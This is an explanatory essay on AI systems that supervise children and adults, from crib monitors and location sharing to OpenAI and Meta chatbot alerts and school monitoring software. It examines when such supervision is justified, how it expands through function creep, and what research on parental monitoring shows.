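# When AI supervision of people should end, narrow or be agreed again

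## AI supervision and the reasons that justify it

AI supervision is the use of an AI system to observe a person, assess what it observes, and alert someone or restrict the person. The term does not cover people overseeing AI. This supervision can begin in the first weeks of life, with a camera over the crib that tracks a baby's breathing. Later, an app can show parents where their child is, school software can scan what the child types, and a chatbot company can offer to warn a parent if a conversation turns to self-harm. Some adults are supervised too, such as older people whose relatives worry about falls.

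Parents now commonly use technology to monitor their children, though not all of it uses AI. Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao report in *Data-Driven Parenting* that 70% of UK parents with children aged 3 to 17 use technology to control what their child can access online, and that around 40 to 50% of parents in the UK and the US track their children's location. The baby monitor company Nanit (2026) says more than one million families use its products.

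Each system has a reason, usually a danger to the child. Such reasons can weaken while the supervision continues, often without anyone noticing.

### The parts of a supervision function

A single product usually does several things, such as sharing a location or sending a self-harm alert, and it helps to treat each as a separate supervision function. A function has five parts: what the system senses, what the model infers, who learns of it, what that person can then do, and what data the system keeps.

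Nanit's breathing alert shows all five. A camera above the crib films the baby, who wears a garment designed to work with the camera's computer vision. The model infers whether breathing motion continues. When it no longer detects any, Nanit sends a notification to the parents' phones, and they can go to the crib. Storage is the part parents see least. *AI Baby Monitors and Consent*, by the blogger rawveg, quotes terms of service under which parents grant the company a perpetual licence over the content they upload, so recordings may still exist years after the child has outgrown the nursery.

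Nanit's *Introducing Sleep Score* describes another use of the same camera, a nightly summary that turns the footage into a single score out of 100. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, the inputs include total sleep time, consistency, efficiency and the effect of parents' visits on the baby's sleep, so the camera measures the adults too. The alert is meant for a possible emergency, while the score is for parents who want to know how the night went, so a good reason for using the alert does not justify the score.

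An invented child, Nell, will meet several of these systems. Her parents put an AI camera over her crib when she is 4 months old. At 9 she gets a phone, and the family turns on location sharing. At 14 she uses a chatbot, and her parents switch on its alerts. At 18 she is an adult. Many children also pass through a school that runs monitoring software on its accounts and laptops. The details differ by product, but the usual pattern looks like this:

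| System | Senses | Infers | Who learns of it | What they can do | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI baby monitor | Video of the crib | Breathing motion, position, quality of sleep | Parents | Go to the crib | Video, nightly scores |
| Location sharing | The phone's position | Arrival, departure, leaving a set area | Parents | Call, or fetch the child | Location history |
| School monitoring software | Searches, documents and messages on school accounts | Signs of self-harm, violence or banned content | School staff, sometimes company reviewers first | Talk to the pupil, call home, discipline, block pages | Flagged text, activity logs |
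| Parental controls on chatbots | The teenager's conversations | Sensitive topics, signs of acute distress | A parent with a linked account | Talk, set hours, switch features off | Conversations, records of alerts |

Plain location sharing is a borderline case of AI supervision, because sending an alert when a phone leaves a set area takes very little judgement. Hertog and colleagues expect AI to give parents ever more specific data about what children do online and offline, so what counts as borderline is likely to change. School software also differs from the rest in that its alerts go to people outside the family, who have the power to punish.

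### Four conditions for a protective justification

The case for supervising someone to protect them depends on four conditions: the person faces a serious risk, cannot manage it alone, has little privacy interest at stake, and has no less intrusive protection. Nell comes close to meeting all four at 4 months, but by 14 she meets each one less well, and some have weakened more than others.

Sleep-related infant deaths are rare. Moon, Carlin and Hand (2022), in *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*, the policy statement of the American Academy of Pediatrics, put the US toll at about 3,500 infants a year, or roughly one birth in a thousand. The figure includes accidental suffocation and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the death of an apparently healthy baby under one year old that a thorough investigation cannot explain. According to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement on Safe Sleep*,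 SIDS peaks between 2 and 4 months, with fewer deaths after 6 months. Nell's camera therefore goes up close to the age of highest SIDS risk. By 14 she has long outgrown the dangers of the crib and faces others, including self-harm, drugs and strangers online, whose seriousness depends heavily on the particular teenager. Foos and Manning, in *The monitored generation*, accept that locating a child can be crucial where there is a severe medical condition or substance abuse. That argument applies only to some teenagers, and being 14 does not by itself show that a girl is one of them.

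Capacity changes more steadily. A 4-month-old cannot call for help or reliably push away a blanket. UNICEF Innocenti's *Growing with Rights* (2026) notes that a newborn has a right to health but cannot judge a decision about surgery, a six-year-old needs guidance on avoiding harm in public places, and a teenager can usually understand the relevant information and make decisions or contribute to them. The change is still incomplete at 14, because reasoning and emotional regulation keep developing into young adulthood. However, Hertog and colleagues argue that children learn to regulate themselves by making choices and, inevitably, mistakes. If they are right, supervision that prevents those choices can prolong the incapacity that justified it.

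An infant has no secrets and doesn't know that a camera is there, so her privacy interest is small, though not zero, since the footage may still exist when she is old enough to mind. Her interest is larger at 14, when she knows that someone may be watching and may have told a chatbot things she has told nobody else. Foos and Manning quote a young person whose online activity would not have upset their parents, but who still objected to showing it to them: "my online world is my own business".

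A teenager also has less intrusive protections. She can text when she arrives, share her location for one evening, or tell a parent that something is wrong. Foos and Manning describe young people who let friends track a taxi ride, and families who agree to share their locations with each other. An infant can do none of this, but the medical evidence makes it doubtful that a monitor is the least intrusive protection she has.

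### Whether infant monitors prevent deaths

Moon and colleagues recommend keeping the crib in the parents' room, near their bed, for at least the first six months, which they say may cut the risk of SIDS by as much as 50%. A parent asleep within arm's reach provides close supervision, but this produces no score or archive. Laying the baby on her back, on a firm, flat surface with no loose bedding, requires no watching.

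Monitors have no comparable record. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to use home cardiorespiratory monitors as a strategy against SIDS, and gives that advice its highest grade of evidence. Moon and colleagues found no data to support using consumer devices, including wearable ones, to reduce deaths. They did not object to parents using them for peace of mind, but worried that the devices would make parents complacent about safe sleep. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration said it knew of no evidence that any baby product now available prevents SIDS or makes it less likely. The joint Canadian statement, which the Canadian Paediatric Society helped to write, takes the same position on home monitors. In University of Utah Health's *Are Wearable Baby Monitors Safe* (2026), a clinician explains that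 paediatricians do not recommend routine home monitoring for healthy infants.

Most of this is an absence of evidence that monitors work, which is weaker than evidence that they fail. Moon and colleagues note that nobody has run randomised trials on sleep-related deaths. This is probably because the deaths are so rare. At the US rate, there would be about ten among 10,000 unmonitored infants in a trial, too few to reveal a modest benefit, so monitors could have a small protective effect that nobody has detected.

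There are reasons to doubt that baby monitors have a large benefit. The Australian charity Red Nose points out in *Monitors are not Needed for Healthy Babies and Toddlers* that a monitor is only an alarm, and a carer still has to respond and know how to resuscitate the baby. The FDA warns that unauthorised devices may miss a real change in a baby's condition, and that parents who rely on alerts may delay seeking treatment. A clinician at University of Utah Health says false alarms also lead to parental anxiety and needless hospital visits.

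Approval as a medical device does not prove that a baby monitor saves lives, and the FDA has authorised no device to prevent SIDS. In 2022 Moon and colleagues described consumer monitors as wellness products outside medical device rules. The FDA now holds that devices marketed as monitoring an infant's vital signs need its authorisation. University of Utah Health says wearable monitors lack FDA approval, but that is too broad, because Owlet's Dream Sock, which is sold over the counter, has FDA clearance. In Britain, Nanit's *When you find yourself checking on baby just one more time* announced that the company's breathing monitor carries the UKCA mark as a medical device. A parent can reasonably take such approvals as a sign that a regulator or assessor has examined the product.

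The remaining reason is reassurance, and the support for it is also thin. The Lullaby Trust's *Monitors* (2026), a factsheet from a UK charity, reports no evidence that monitors improve parents' mental health. The charity nonetheless accepts that a monitor can give peace of mind, and its support programme tends to recommend simple movement monitors, none of which need WiFi. Reassurance is a reasonable motive for buying a camera but a poor guide to when to remove it, because a parent's wish to know that a child is safe has no set end date, whereas SIDS by definition ends at the first birthday.

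### Evolving capacities

Human rights law addresses the change between Nell at 4 months and Nell at 14. Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect the right and duty of parents to guide their child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". This means parental direction should give way as the child becomes able to decide. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the Convention.

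According to the Committee on the Rights of the Child (2023), which monitors the treaty, parents have to turn direction into reminders and advice as children gain knowledge and experience, and later into an exchange on an equal footing. The Committee sets no age for this, but it expects parents to keep adjusting, to ask for the child's views, and to give those views more weight as the child matures. It also treats this principle as a protection against arbitrary control by the family, which matters when the supervisor is a parent and no outside authority is watching.

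UNICEF Innocenti distinguishes cognitive, physical, social, emotional and moral capacities, which develop at different rates, and concludes that age alone is never an adequate proxy for them. It still accepts fixed legal ages in some areas, because laws often need a clear cutoff. For a family, these different rates are a reason to judge each function of supervision separately. At 14, Nell may be able to cross a city safely but not to get herself through a suicidal crisis. Her family would then still have reason to keep a self-harm alert, even though most of the reason for sharing her location had gone.

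The Convention on the Rights of the Child does not give teenagers a veto over supervision. Article 5 protects parents' guidance as well as the child's growing independence, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child rejects any reading that relies on one element and ignores the rest. UNICEF Innocenti warns that overprotection can silence children and underprotection can expose them to danger. The Convention binds states, not parents or the companies that sell monitoring tools, so within a family it serves mostly as a standard for good guidance.

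### Two ways of exceeding a justification

Supervision can go beyond the reasons that justified it because the system changes. A crib camera first used to watch a sleeping baby gains breathing alerts, growth measurements and a nightly score. A school that bought software to block pornography might later use it to flag essays that sound sad. Surveillance scholars such as Bert-Jaap Koops call a system's expansion beyond its original purposes "function creep".

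The person being supervised can also change while the system stays the same. Foos and Manning relate a friend's account of a 19-year-old university student whose parents had put a tracking app on his phone in high school and insisted that he keep it when he moved out. His mother would call whenever an alert showed him outside a set radius. One morning she saw that he was not at his dormitory, and when he did not answer his phone at 8 am, she had the campus police check on him. He had spent the night at a friend's place. Nothing in the story suggests that the app had changed since he was in high school, but he had grown up, and the original reasons for tracking him no longer fit his age.

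Both are forms of scope creep, in which supervision extends to more purposes, people, data or years than its original justification supports. The second form is harder to notice because a child's growing up triggers no notice, whereas a changed system usually leaves some trace, such as an update notice or new terms to accept. Purpose limitation, the data protection rule against using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for, mainly addresses the first form. Nell's location sharing could run from age 9 to 18 with the same stated purpose, her safety, and the same data going to the same two parents, even though it would be tracking an adult from her eighteenth birthday.

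## How supervision expands once it is in place

Suppose Nell's parents linked her ChatGPT account to theirs in October 2025, when OpenAI alerted parents only to possible self-harm. By the following September, the same link would also have covered bans for violent activity and signs of disordered eating, without her parents making another choice. The monitoring would have expanded even though Nell was a year older, which if anything weakened the case for watching her.

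### Function creep and ordinary innovation

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" to criticise new technology, but none was about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", which is roughly the job people understand the system to do. The change is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. It is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible because people take it for a small step. As a result, they don't have the argument they would have had if they had noticed the transformation.

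Innovation can change what a system does as much as function creep can, but Koops argues that in function creep, people have not properly acknowledged the change as one that needs discussion. A school's pornography filter that starts flagging sad essays now does something different, but a school board that hears only about "the latest update" may never debate it. So a company can announce a change on its own blog and still produce function creep if it presents a new kind of monitoring as a minor improvement.

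An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that this definition treats function creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems are normally repurposed, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. That seems right about chatbots and monitoring software, but the definition still holds, since a change can be both routine and unacknowledged. The debate should happen earlier, though, because a family or school that expects a system to gain functions can ask about the likely ones before switching it on.

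### Why supervision tends to grow

In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast two explanations for the spread of surveillance. Technological determinists think it spreads automatically, while other scholars attribute it to users who find new uses for their tools. Neither explanation quite fits the products discussed here, because companies decide what a chatbot alert covers and can decide otherwise. The incentives of those companies, and of schools and parents, explain more of this expansion.

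Cost is the simplest reason supervision expands. A self-harm alert is expensive to build because it needs a model that can recognise worrying conversations, people to review what it flags, a link between the teenager's account and a parent's, and a way to reach that parent. Once all this exists, an alert about another danger probably needs little more than a new category for the model and new guidance for the reviewers. For the family, though, each added category brings its own false alarms and discloses something else about the teenager.

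Blame also pushes companies toward more supervision. If a company fails to notice that a teenager is suicidal, there may be a death, a lawsuit and a news story, whereas a needless alert to a teenager's parents leads to an unpleasant evening that nobody outside the family hears about. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged teenager is really in danger, *L* how bad it is to stay silent when she is, and *c* how bad it is to send an alert when she is not. Sending the alert makes sense whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). If silence is 99 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1%, and among the most doubtful cases that still trigger an alert, 99 in 100 will be false.

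A low threshold can be reasonable, since a death is far worse than an awkward conversation. The difficulty is deciding whose harms to include in *c*. A false alarm harms the company mostly by annoying parents, who then stop reading its messages. The teenager may lose the one place where she felt able to talk, but that loss hardly affects the company. A company that counts only the harms to itself will therefore set the threshold too low, and will add categories of alert that it would reject if it counted everyone's.

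Outside pressure also mostly pushes companies to supervise more. Windows Central's *OpenAI introduces parental controls* noted that the 2025 controls arrived a month after a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their child's suicide. Hemmadi's *OpenAI adds to parental controls* (2026) reported that lawyers for affected families criticised those controls as insufficient because they work only if parents already know that their child uses ChatGPT. Rivals add to the pressure, because once one large company warns parents, another that doesn't starts to look negligent. The news outlet Semafor described Meta's chatbot alerts as following OpenAI's lead.

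Companies usually make someone responsible for launching a function but not for ending it. A product team gets credit for a new safety feature, which the company announces with supportive quotes from experts, but nobody gets similar credit for showing that a feature is no longer useful. Meta promised to keep monitoring whether its alerts were set correctly, which is more than many suppliers offer, but it named no result that would lead it to withdraw them. Removing an alert is also risky for whoever does it, because the next tragedy might be one the alert would have caught. Koops connects function creep with "ratchet effects", which make a step easy to take and hard to reverse.

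Whatever the company adds then stays in place by default. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that safety notifications are on from the moment a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Parents who do nothing keep them, including kinds of alert added after they linked. The teenager can unlink at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent, so a teenager who leaves with nothing to hide will look much like one who is hiding something.

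### Two sequences at OpenAI and Meta

Supervision can grow in purpose, people, data or time. The dated changes at OpenAI and Meta show growth in the first three.

| Date | Change | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI begins alerting parents to possible self-harm | Starting point |
| February 2026 | Meta announces alerts on repeated self-harm searches on Instagram | Starting point |
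| April 2026 | Meta shows parents the topics of the past week's chats with its AI | Purpose and data |
| May 2026 | OpenAI offers self-harm alerts to adults who choose a contact | People |
| May to August 2026 | Meta takes its search alerts to more countries, then worldwide | People |
| July 2026 | OpenAI adds alerts about bans for violent activity | Purpose |
| July 2026 | Meta adds alerts on self-harm in chats with its AI | Data |
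| August 2026 | OpenAI adds alerts about eating disorders | Purpose |
| In development | Meta plans emergency referrals from AI chats, for adults and teenagers | People and data |

Neither company has extended its parental supervision to later ages, and OpenAI ends parental controls when it identifies a user as 18 or older.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI gave a narrow reason for the first alerts in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). It said that some teenagers turn to ChatGPT in hard moments, and that it wanted parents to know if something might be seriously wrong. Its systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small trained team then reviews the case. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted that some alarms would be false but argued that this was better than staying silent.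 The same post said that OpenAI was already working out, on launch day, when to contact the police or emergency services.

In May 2026 OpenAI offered similar alerts to adults, a much larger population. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this as an extension of the parental notifications, and justifies it on the grounds that social connection protects against suicide. The adult version gives the person under supervision much more control. She is included only if she chooses to enrol. She also picks the adult who will hear about a crisis, and can remove that person at any time. Before a reviewer looks at the case, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact herself.

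On 13 July 2026 OpenAI announced a different kind of change in an update to the launch post, whose German edition is titled *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025). OpenAI would now also notify parents about other situations in which a teenager might need urgent adult support, including a ban for violent activity. It described the new notifications as narrow and ruled out fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger as grounds for them. A system introduced to protect a teenager from herself could now also report her as a possible danger to others. Both can be reasons to tell a parent, but reporting her as a danger to others is closer to an accusation, and a parent may respond with punishment instead of help.

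According to Hemmadi, OpenAI had promised in February 2026 to update its policies on alerting the authorities, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company did not warn police about troubling chats between ChatGPT and the teenager who carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Governments were also considering bans on chatbots for children. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which came out three days after the update, argued against keeping teenagers away from AI and said that their access must come with protections. So more supervision was also part of OpenAI's case for keeping its teenage users. This gave the company a reason to add the violence alerts whether or not they worked well, though it doesn't make the alerts wrong.

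The August change came with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which promised stronger built-in protections and more controls for parents. OpenAI now says on its help page that reviewers may notify parents of behaviour that "may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern". This is a looser standard than the one used in 2025, which was acute distress. Trained staff review alerts about self-harm and eating before any message goes out, but OpenAI says only that the process for alerts about banned accounts "may differ".

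Whether even the first of these functions works is disputed. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's media charity Common Sense Media, tested it for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026). Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings.

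OpenAI warns that alerts may take a few hours to start after accounts are linked, which might explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. If so, they are weaker and more intrusive than parents would suppose, since they could miss a first cry for help while relying on weeks of earlier conversation. Adding to the list of dangers each year can reassure parents without protecting anyone.

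#### Meta

Meta's alerts to parents began with searches. The company announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would tell parents if a teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Instagram already blocked those searches and pointed teenagers to helplines, but Meta now wanted parents to be able to step in. Only families enrolled in Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts. Meta set the threshold at a few searches, partly because too many notifications would make all of them less useful. Ortutay (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that Meta was then in the middle of two trials and defending itself in a case over harms to children.

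In April 2026, Meta extended supervision beyond emergencies by letting supervising parents see which topics their teenager had raised with its chatbot, Meta AI, over the past seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes this as a way to help parents guide their teenagers in using AI, and includes suggested questions to open a conversation. Topics range from school and travel to health and wellbeing, and Meta lists a topic even when the chatbot declined to answer. Unlike search alerts, which concern the small minority of teenagers who look for self-harm content, the weekly list covers every supervised teenager who uses the chatbot, whether or not anything is wrong.

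Of all the changes in the table, this one fits Koops's definition best. It replaced a warning about danger with a regular account of ordinary life. Meta presented it as one more feature of a supervision product that already let parents set time limits and see whom their teenager had been messaging, and called it "just the starting point". Meta also reported that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, so each new feature reaches more people than the one before.

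In July Meta combined the two functions. It said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* that a dedicated AI system would look for chats suggesting that a teenager might be at risk, and that people would check every flagged chat before an alert went out. Meta had promised something similar in February, noting that teenagers were increasingly turning to AI for support. The purpose stayed the same, but the data became far more personal, because a conversation reveals more about a person than a search term does. The trigger also became more sensitive. The search alert requires several attempts, but a single clear reference to self-harm in a chat can be enough, even if it is subtle. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent.

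Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that anyone, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide. It says this builds on an existing practice, under which it made over 19,000 referrals last year about people whose posts suggested a credible risk. But people choose to show their posts to others, while someone typing to a chatbot may believe that nobody else will read the conversation. Meta's announcement mentions no enrolment for adults, whereas OpenAI asks them to opt in. Meta is therefore extending a function that began with the parents of supervised teenagers to adults who never agreed to supervision.

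#### Sorting adults from teenagers

Protections for teenagers also spread to adults because a company cannot find its teenage users without sorting everyone by age. OpenAI now estimates users' ages from details such as when they are active and what they discuss, and it places anyone it judges to be under 18 in the teenage version. Meta announced that its AI would scan photos and videos for clues such as height or bone structure, and would read whole profiles for mentions of birthdays or school grades. Meta says this is not facial recognition because the system does not identify anyone, but adults' photos still go through an age check meant to protect children. The sorting is also unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version of ChatGPT, even when the testers said they were 13.

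### School monitoring software

American schools began with limited monitoring duties. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that accept certain federal discounts on internet access to block obscene images and to have a policy of monitoring what minors do online, but it does not require them to track identifiable pupils. UK safeguarding rules also expect schools to filter and monitor. Many schools now use software that scans pupils' documents and messages for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. Because the software is tied to the pupil's account or laptop, it also works at home.

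O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) set out to learn what the suppliers offer. They searched a database of government purchasing and a directory of educational technology, found 14 companies, and had two coders analyse every company's website independently until they agreed on all of it. The results show how far the task has grown:

- 12 of the 14 companies report monitoring pupils around the clock, outside school as well as in it.
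- 10 use AI to flag pupils' activity automatically.
- 6 report having a team of people who check what the software flags.
- 2 offer a crisis response by their own staff, who may contact the police at their discretion.

These figures come from what companies say about themselves. They do not show how many schools switch each feature on, and a company may have human reviewers without advertising them. The hours are still the clearest example in this field of monitoring spreading to more of the week, since the need to keep order in school does not obviously justify monitoring on a Saturday night. Pupils who can afford their own laptop can use it for private writing such as a diary, and O'Daffer and Bloss add that those who have only a school device are watched more heavily.

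#### Evidence on suicide prevention

Suicide prevention is the best argument for monitoring at night, because a crisis can happen outside school hours. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, a 2023 report from the research organisation RAND, Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed school staff and others, who described alerts that had identified at-risk pupils whom adults might otherwise have missed. These accounts deserve weight, since a teenager who tells nobody may still type something. But the researchers found very little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it improves outcomes for pupils. They also warned about privacy, unequal treatment, and communities that lack the mental health services to follow up on alerts.

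The evidence is therefore better for detection than for prevention. Individual rescues show that the software sometimes finds a child in danger, but not how often it misses one, or whether pupils who know about the monitoring stop writing about their feelings anywhere an adult might see.

#### False alarms

Even fairly accurate software will produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 50 are at serious risk in a given month. If the software flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it produces 40 correct flags and 199 wrong ones, so only about one flag in six is right. If human reviewers then discard three-quarters of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, the school still receives about 50 false alarms alongside 40 real ones. Human review therefore matters, yet fewer than half of the companies report having reviewers.

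Figures from a real district are consistent with this. For *Students have been called to the office* (2025), Lurye of the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the district used monitoring software called Gaggle. Over ten months Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. About a third of the incidents did seem to merit some attention, and a school might accept that ratio if each false alarm led to no more than a short, kind conversation with the pupil.

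An alert from school monitoring software can have serious consequences. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people while chatting with friends on a school account. The software, made by Gaggle, flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. Gaggle sells its software as an early warning, but the school and the police decide how to respond, so the software's stated purpose gives pupils little protection.

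#### Discipline, outing and litigation

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, surveyed teachers, parents and pupils for *Hidden Harms* (2022). Teachers reported that schools used monitoring for discipline more often than for safety. Of the teachers whose schools monitored pupils, 44% knew of a pupil whom the police had contacted because of it. Among LGBTQ+ pupils, 29% said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, revealing their sexuality or gender identity without consent. Several pupils can report the same incident, so the figure is not the share of pupils outed, but it does suggest that many pupils have seen it happen.

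Software that searches pupils' writing for signs of distress can also out them. A pupil who writes about being gay and unhappy may trigger a self-harm alert, and the adult who opens it learns both things. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports possible cases in Vancouver, Washington, where the district accidentally released almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents to reporters who had asked for records about the software. The documents included writing by at least six pupils whom the alerts had potentially outed to school staff. The release was a further harm, and it was possible only because the software had collected the pupils' private writing.

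In August 2025 current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in federal court. They argued that constant scanning of their files was an unconstitutional search and had interfered with student journalism. Gaggle had flagged art students' photographs as possible nudity, though the pupils said the people in them were clothed. Most of the lawsuits described above blame a company for doing too little. If pupils can win money from a school for watching too much, administrators in Kansas and elsewhere will have a financial reason to avoid needless monitoring.

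### Telling a justified extension from creep

There is a good case that the sequences above show two companies improving their products, and that "creep" is just a rude word for this. People learn about dangers after they build a system, and it would be foolish to limit a protective tool to what its designers knew at launch. Few people discussed suicide with chatbots before chatbots became popular, so nobody could have designed for it earlier. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had reason to reconsider how it responds when a user appears violent, and many parents would be appalled to discover that a company had banned their child for violent activity without telling them.

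Sometimes that will be true. A useful test is to ask whether the added function would be justified if a company or school had to introduce it today, by itself, to people whom nobody was watching. Its backers would have to name the danger, show that the function detects it reasonably well, and meet the same four conditions as any other protective supervision. They could not rely on the fact that families had already linked their accounts or that the software was already on the laptop.

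Adding a function to a system that is already running takes less money and engineering time than building it from scratch, so one might object that the test rejects some functions that are worth adding. But the teenager loses almost as much privacy either way. If the model already reads her conversations, a new category adds little extra scanning, yet it still sends her parents a new kind of fact about her. The saving goes to the company, so it cannot offset her loss of privacy.

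OpenAI's violence alerts are fairly well justified. The danger is serious, recent events gave the company a reason to act, and the trigger is a ban that it would have imposed anyway. Their weak point is review, because a mistaken ban would now also lead to a mistaken message to a parent. Doctors knew how dangerous eating disorders were long before 2025, so the case for the eating disorder alerts depends on how well they work, but the Institute's testers received none on newly linked accounts.

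Meta's self-harm alerts on AI chats also respond to a serious danger, and a person reviews each alert before it is sent. Whether they pass depends mainly on how many are false, which Meta has not published. The weekly list of topics fails because no particular danger justifies it, it covers teenagers who show no sign of trouble, and a parent who wants to know what her daughter talks about with a chatbot can ask her. The planned emergency referrals are harder to judge. Someone about to die may be unable to help herself, but Meta reports how many referrals it has made without saying how many involved a person in danger, and an unexpected visit from the police can itself be dangerous.

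In schools, whether monitoring is acceptable depends on its use. Monitoring for suicide risk at night could be acceptable if a trained person is awake to respond and the district counts its false alarms. Without a responder, the system collects children's private writing that nobody reads until staff return. Using the same flags for discipline is not acceptable, because a school would struggle to get any parent to agree to having their child's messages read at home for the purpose of punishment.

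## What parental monitoring does as children grow up

Chatbot alerts and location apps are based on the assumption that a teenager is safer when her parents know more about her. Psychologists have studied that assumption for decades, mostly in families where parents did the monitoring themselves, by asking questions and setting rules. They have found that children of well-informed parents tend to get into less trouble, but they disagree about why, and the reason affects what an AI system could add.

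### What the early studies measured

*The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* (Lionetti, Palladino and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of parental monitoring to the 1950s, when researchers reported that the parents of antisocial children kept relatively poor track of their children's free time. Later studies linked closer monitoring to less delinquency and drug use, and the advice to monitor spread well beyond psychology. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, recall television adverts that asked parents whether they knew where their children were at 10 o'clock.

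The evidence didn't fully support the advice. Psychologists defined monitoring as something parents do, such as tracking where a child goes and with whom, but most measured it by asking teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about those things. A mother might know where her daughter was on Friday night because she asked, because she requires her daughter to tell her, because another parent rang, or because her daughter came home and talked about it. The questionnaires counted all of these as monitoring, even when the mother had only listened.

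### Stattin and Kerr's reinterpretation

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, separated what parents know from how they come to know it. They surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents about three ways parents get this knowledge. Parents can ask the child, or people such as her friends, for information (solicitation). They can require it, for instance with a rule that she must say where she is going before she leaves (control). Or the child can tell them freely (disclosure).

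Most of what parents knew came from their children's disclosure. Disclosure was also the source of knowledge most closely linked to delinquency, which Stattin and Kerr measured broadly, as norm-breaking, and narrowly, as contact with the police. The result held for boys and girls, for parents' answers and children's, and for children with and without behaviour problems. They concluded that telling parents to track and surveil their children was not the best advice, and that researchers should find out what makes children willing to talk.

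Kerr and Stattin published another study the same year, of 1,186 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, that covered several forms of adjustment besides delinquency. According to Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, disclosure again predicted adjustment better than solicitation or control did.

It is less clear why disclosure does better. It may be more accurate, since a teenager who is asked directly can lie. If so, software that reads Nell's conversations might inform her parents at least as well as she would. But disclosure may also be a sign of a good relationship, in which she doesn't want to disappoint her parents and will listen to their advice. An alert would then give them the information without the relationship that made it useful. Or good behaviour may lead to disclosure, because a teenager who has done nothing wrong has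 little to hide. In that case, extracting the same information from a teenager who is in trouble would not make her behave like one who isn't.

The questionnaire also has a problem. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item in Stattin and Kerr's disclosure scale asked about willingness to tell, and that later researchers identified some of the others as measures of secrecy. Teenagers who break rules have an obvious reason to keep secrets, so a scale that counts secrecy as low disclosure will correlate with delinquency partly because of how it was built.

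The choice of survey items can change the results. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. At first they found that parents' questions did not predict how much adolescents disclosed later. When they dropped two items about secrecy and kept the three about voluntary telling, parents who asked more did hear slightly more later. So asking is probably less futile than the Swedish results suggested.

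### Replies in defence of parents

Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler replied to Stattin and Kerr in 2004, worried that readers would conclude that parents hardly matter. They used a survey of nearly 4,000 American high school students and followed 2,568 of them for a year. As Soenens and colleagues describe the results, parental warmth, active monitoring and control were each associated with greater parental knowledge, which was associated with less substance use and delinquency. Among teenagers whose parents knew equally much about them, more control was also directly associated with slightly less trouble.

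Fletcher and colleagues, however, meant something different by control than Stattin and Kerr did. They asked how far parents decided matters such as dating and spending money, whereas the Swedish scale mainly measured whether adolescents had to report to their parents or get permission. Their defence of monitoring itself was weaker. *Parents' ability to discourage adolescent problem behavior* (Innovations Report, 2004), a summary of the article, states that parents' monitoring efforts did not predict changes in problem behaviour over time. The study is therefore better evidence for setting limits than for watching, and parents can set limits, such as an eleven o'clock curfew, without tracking a child's phone.

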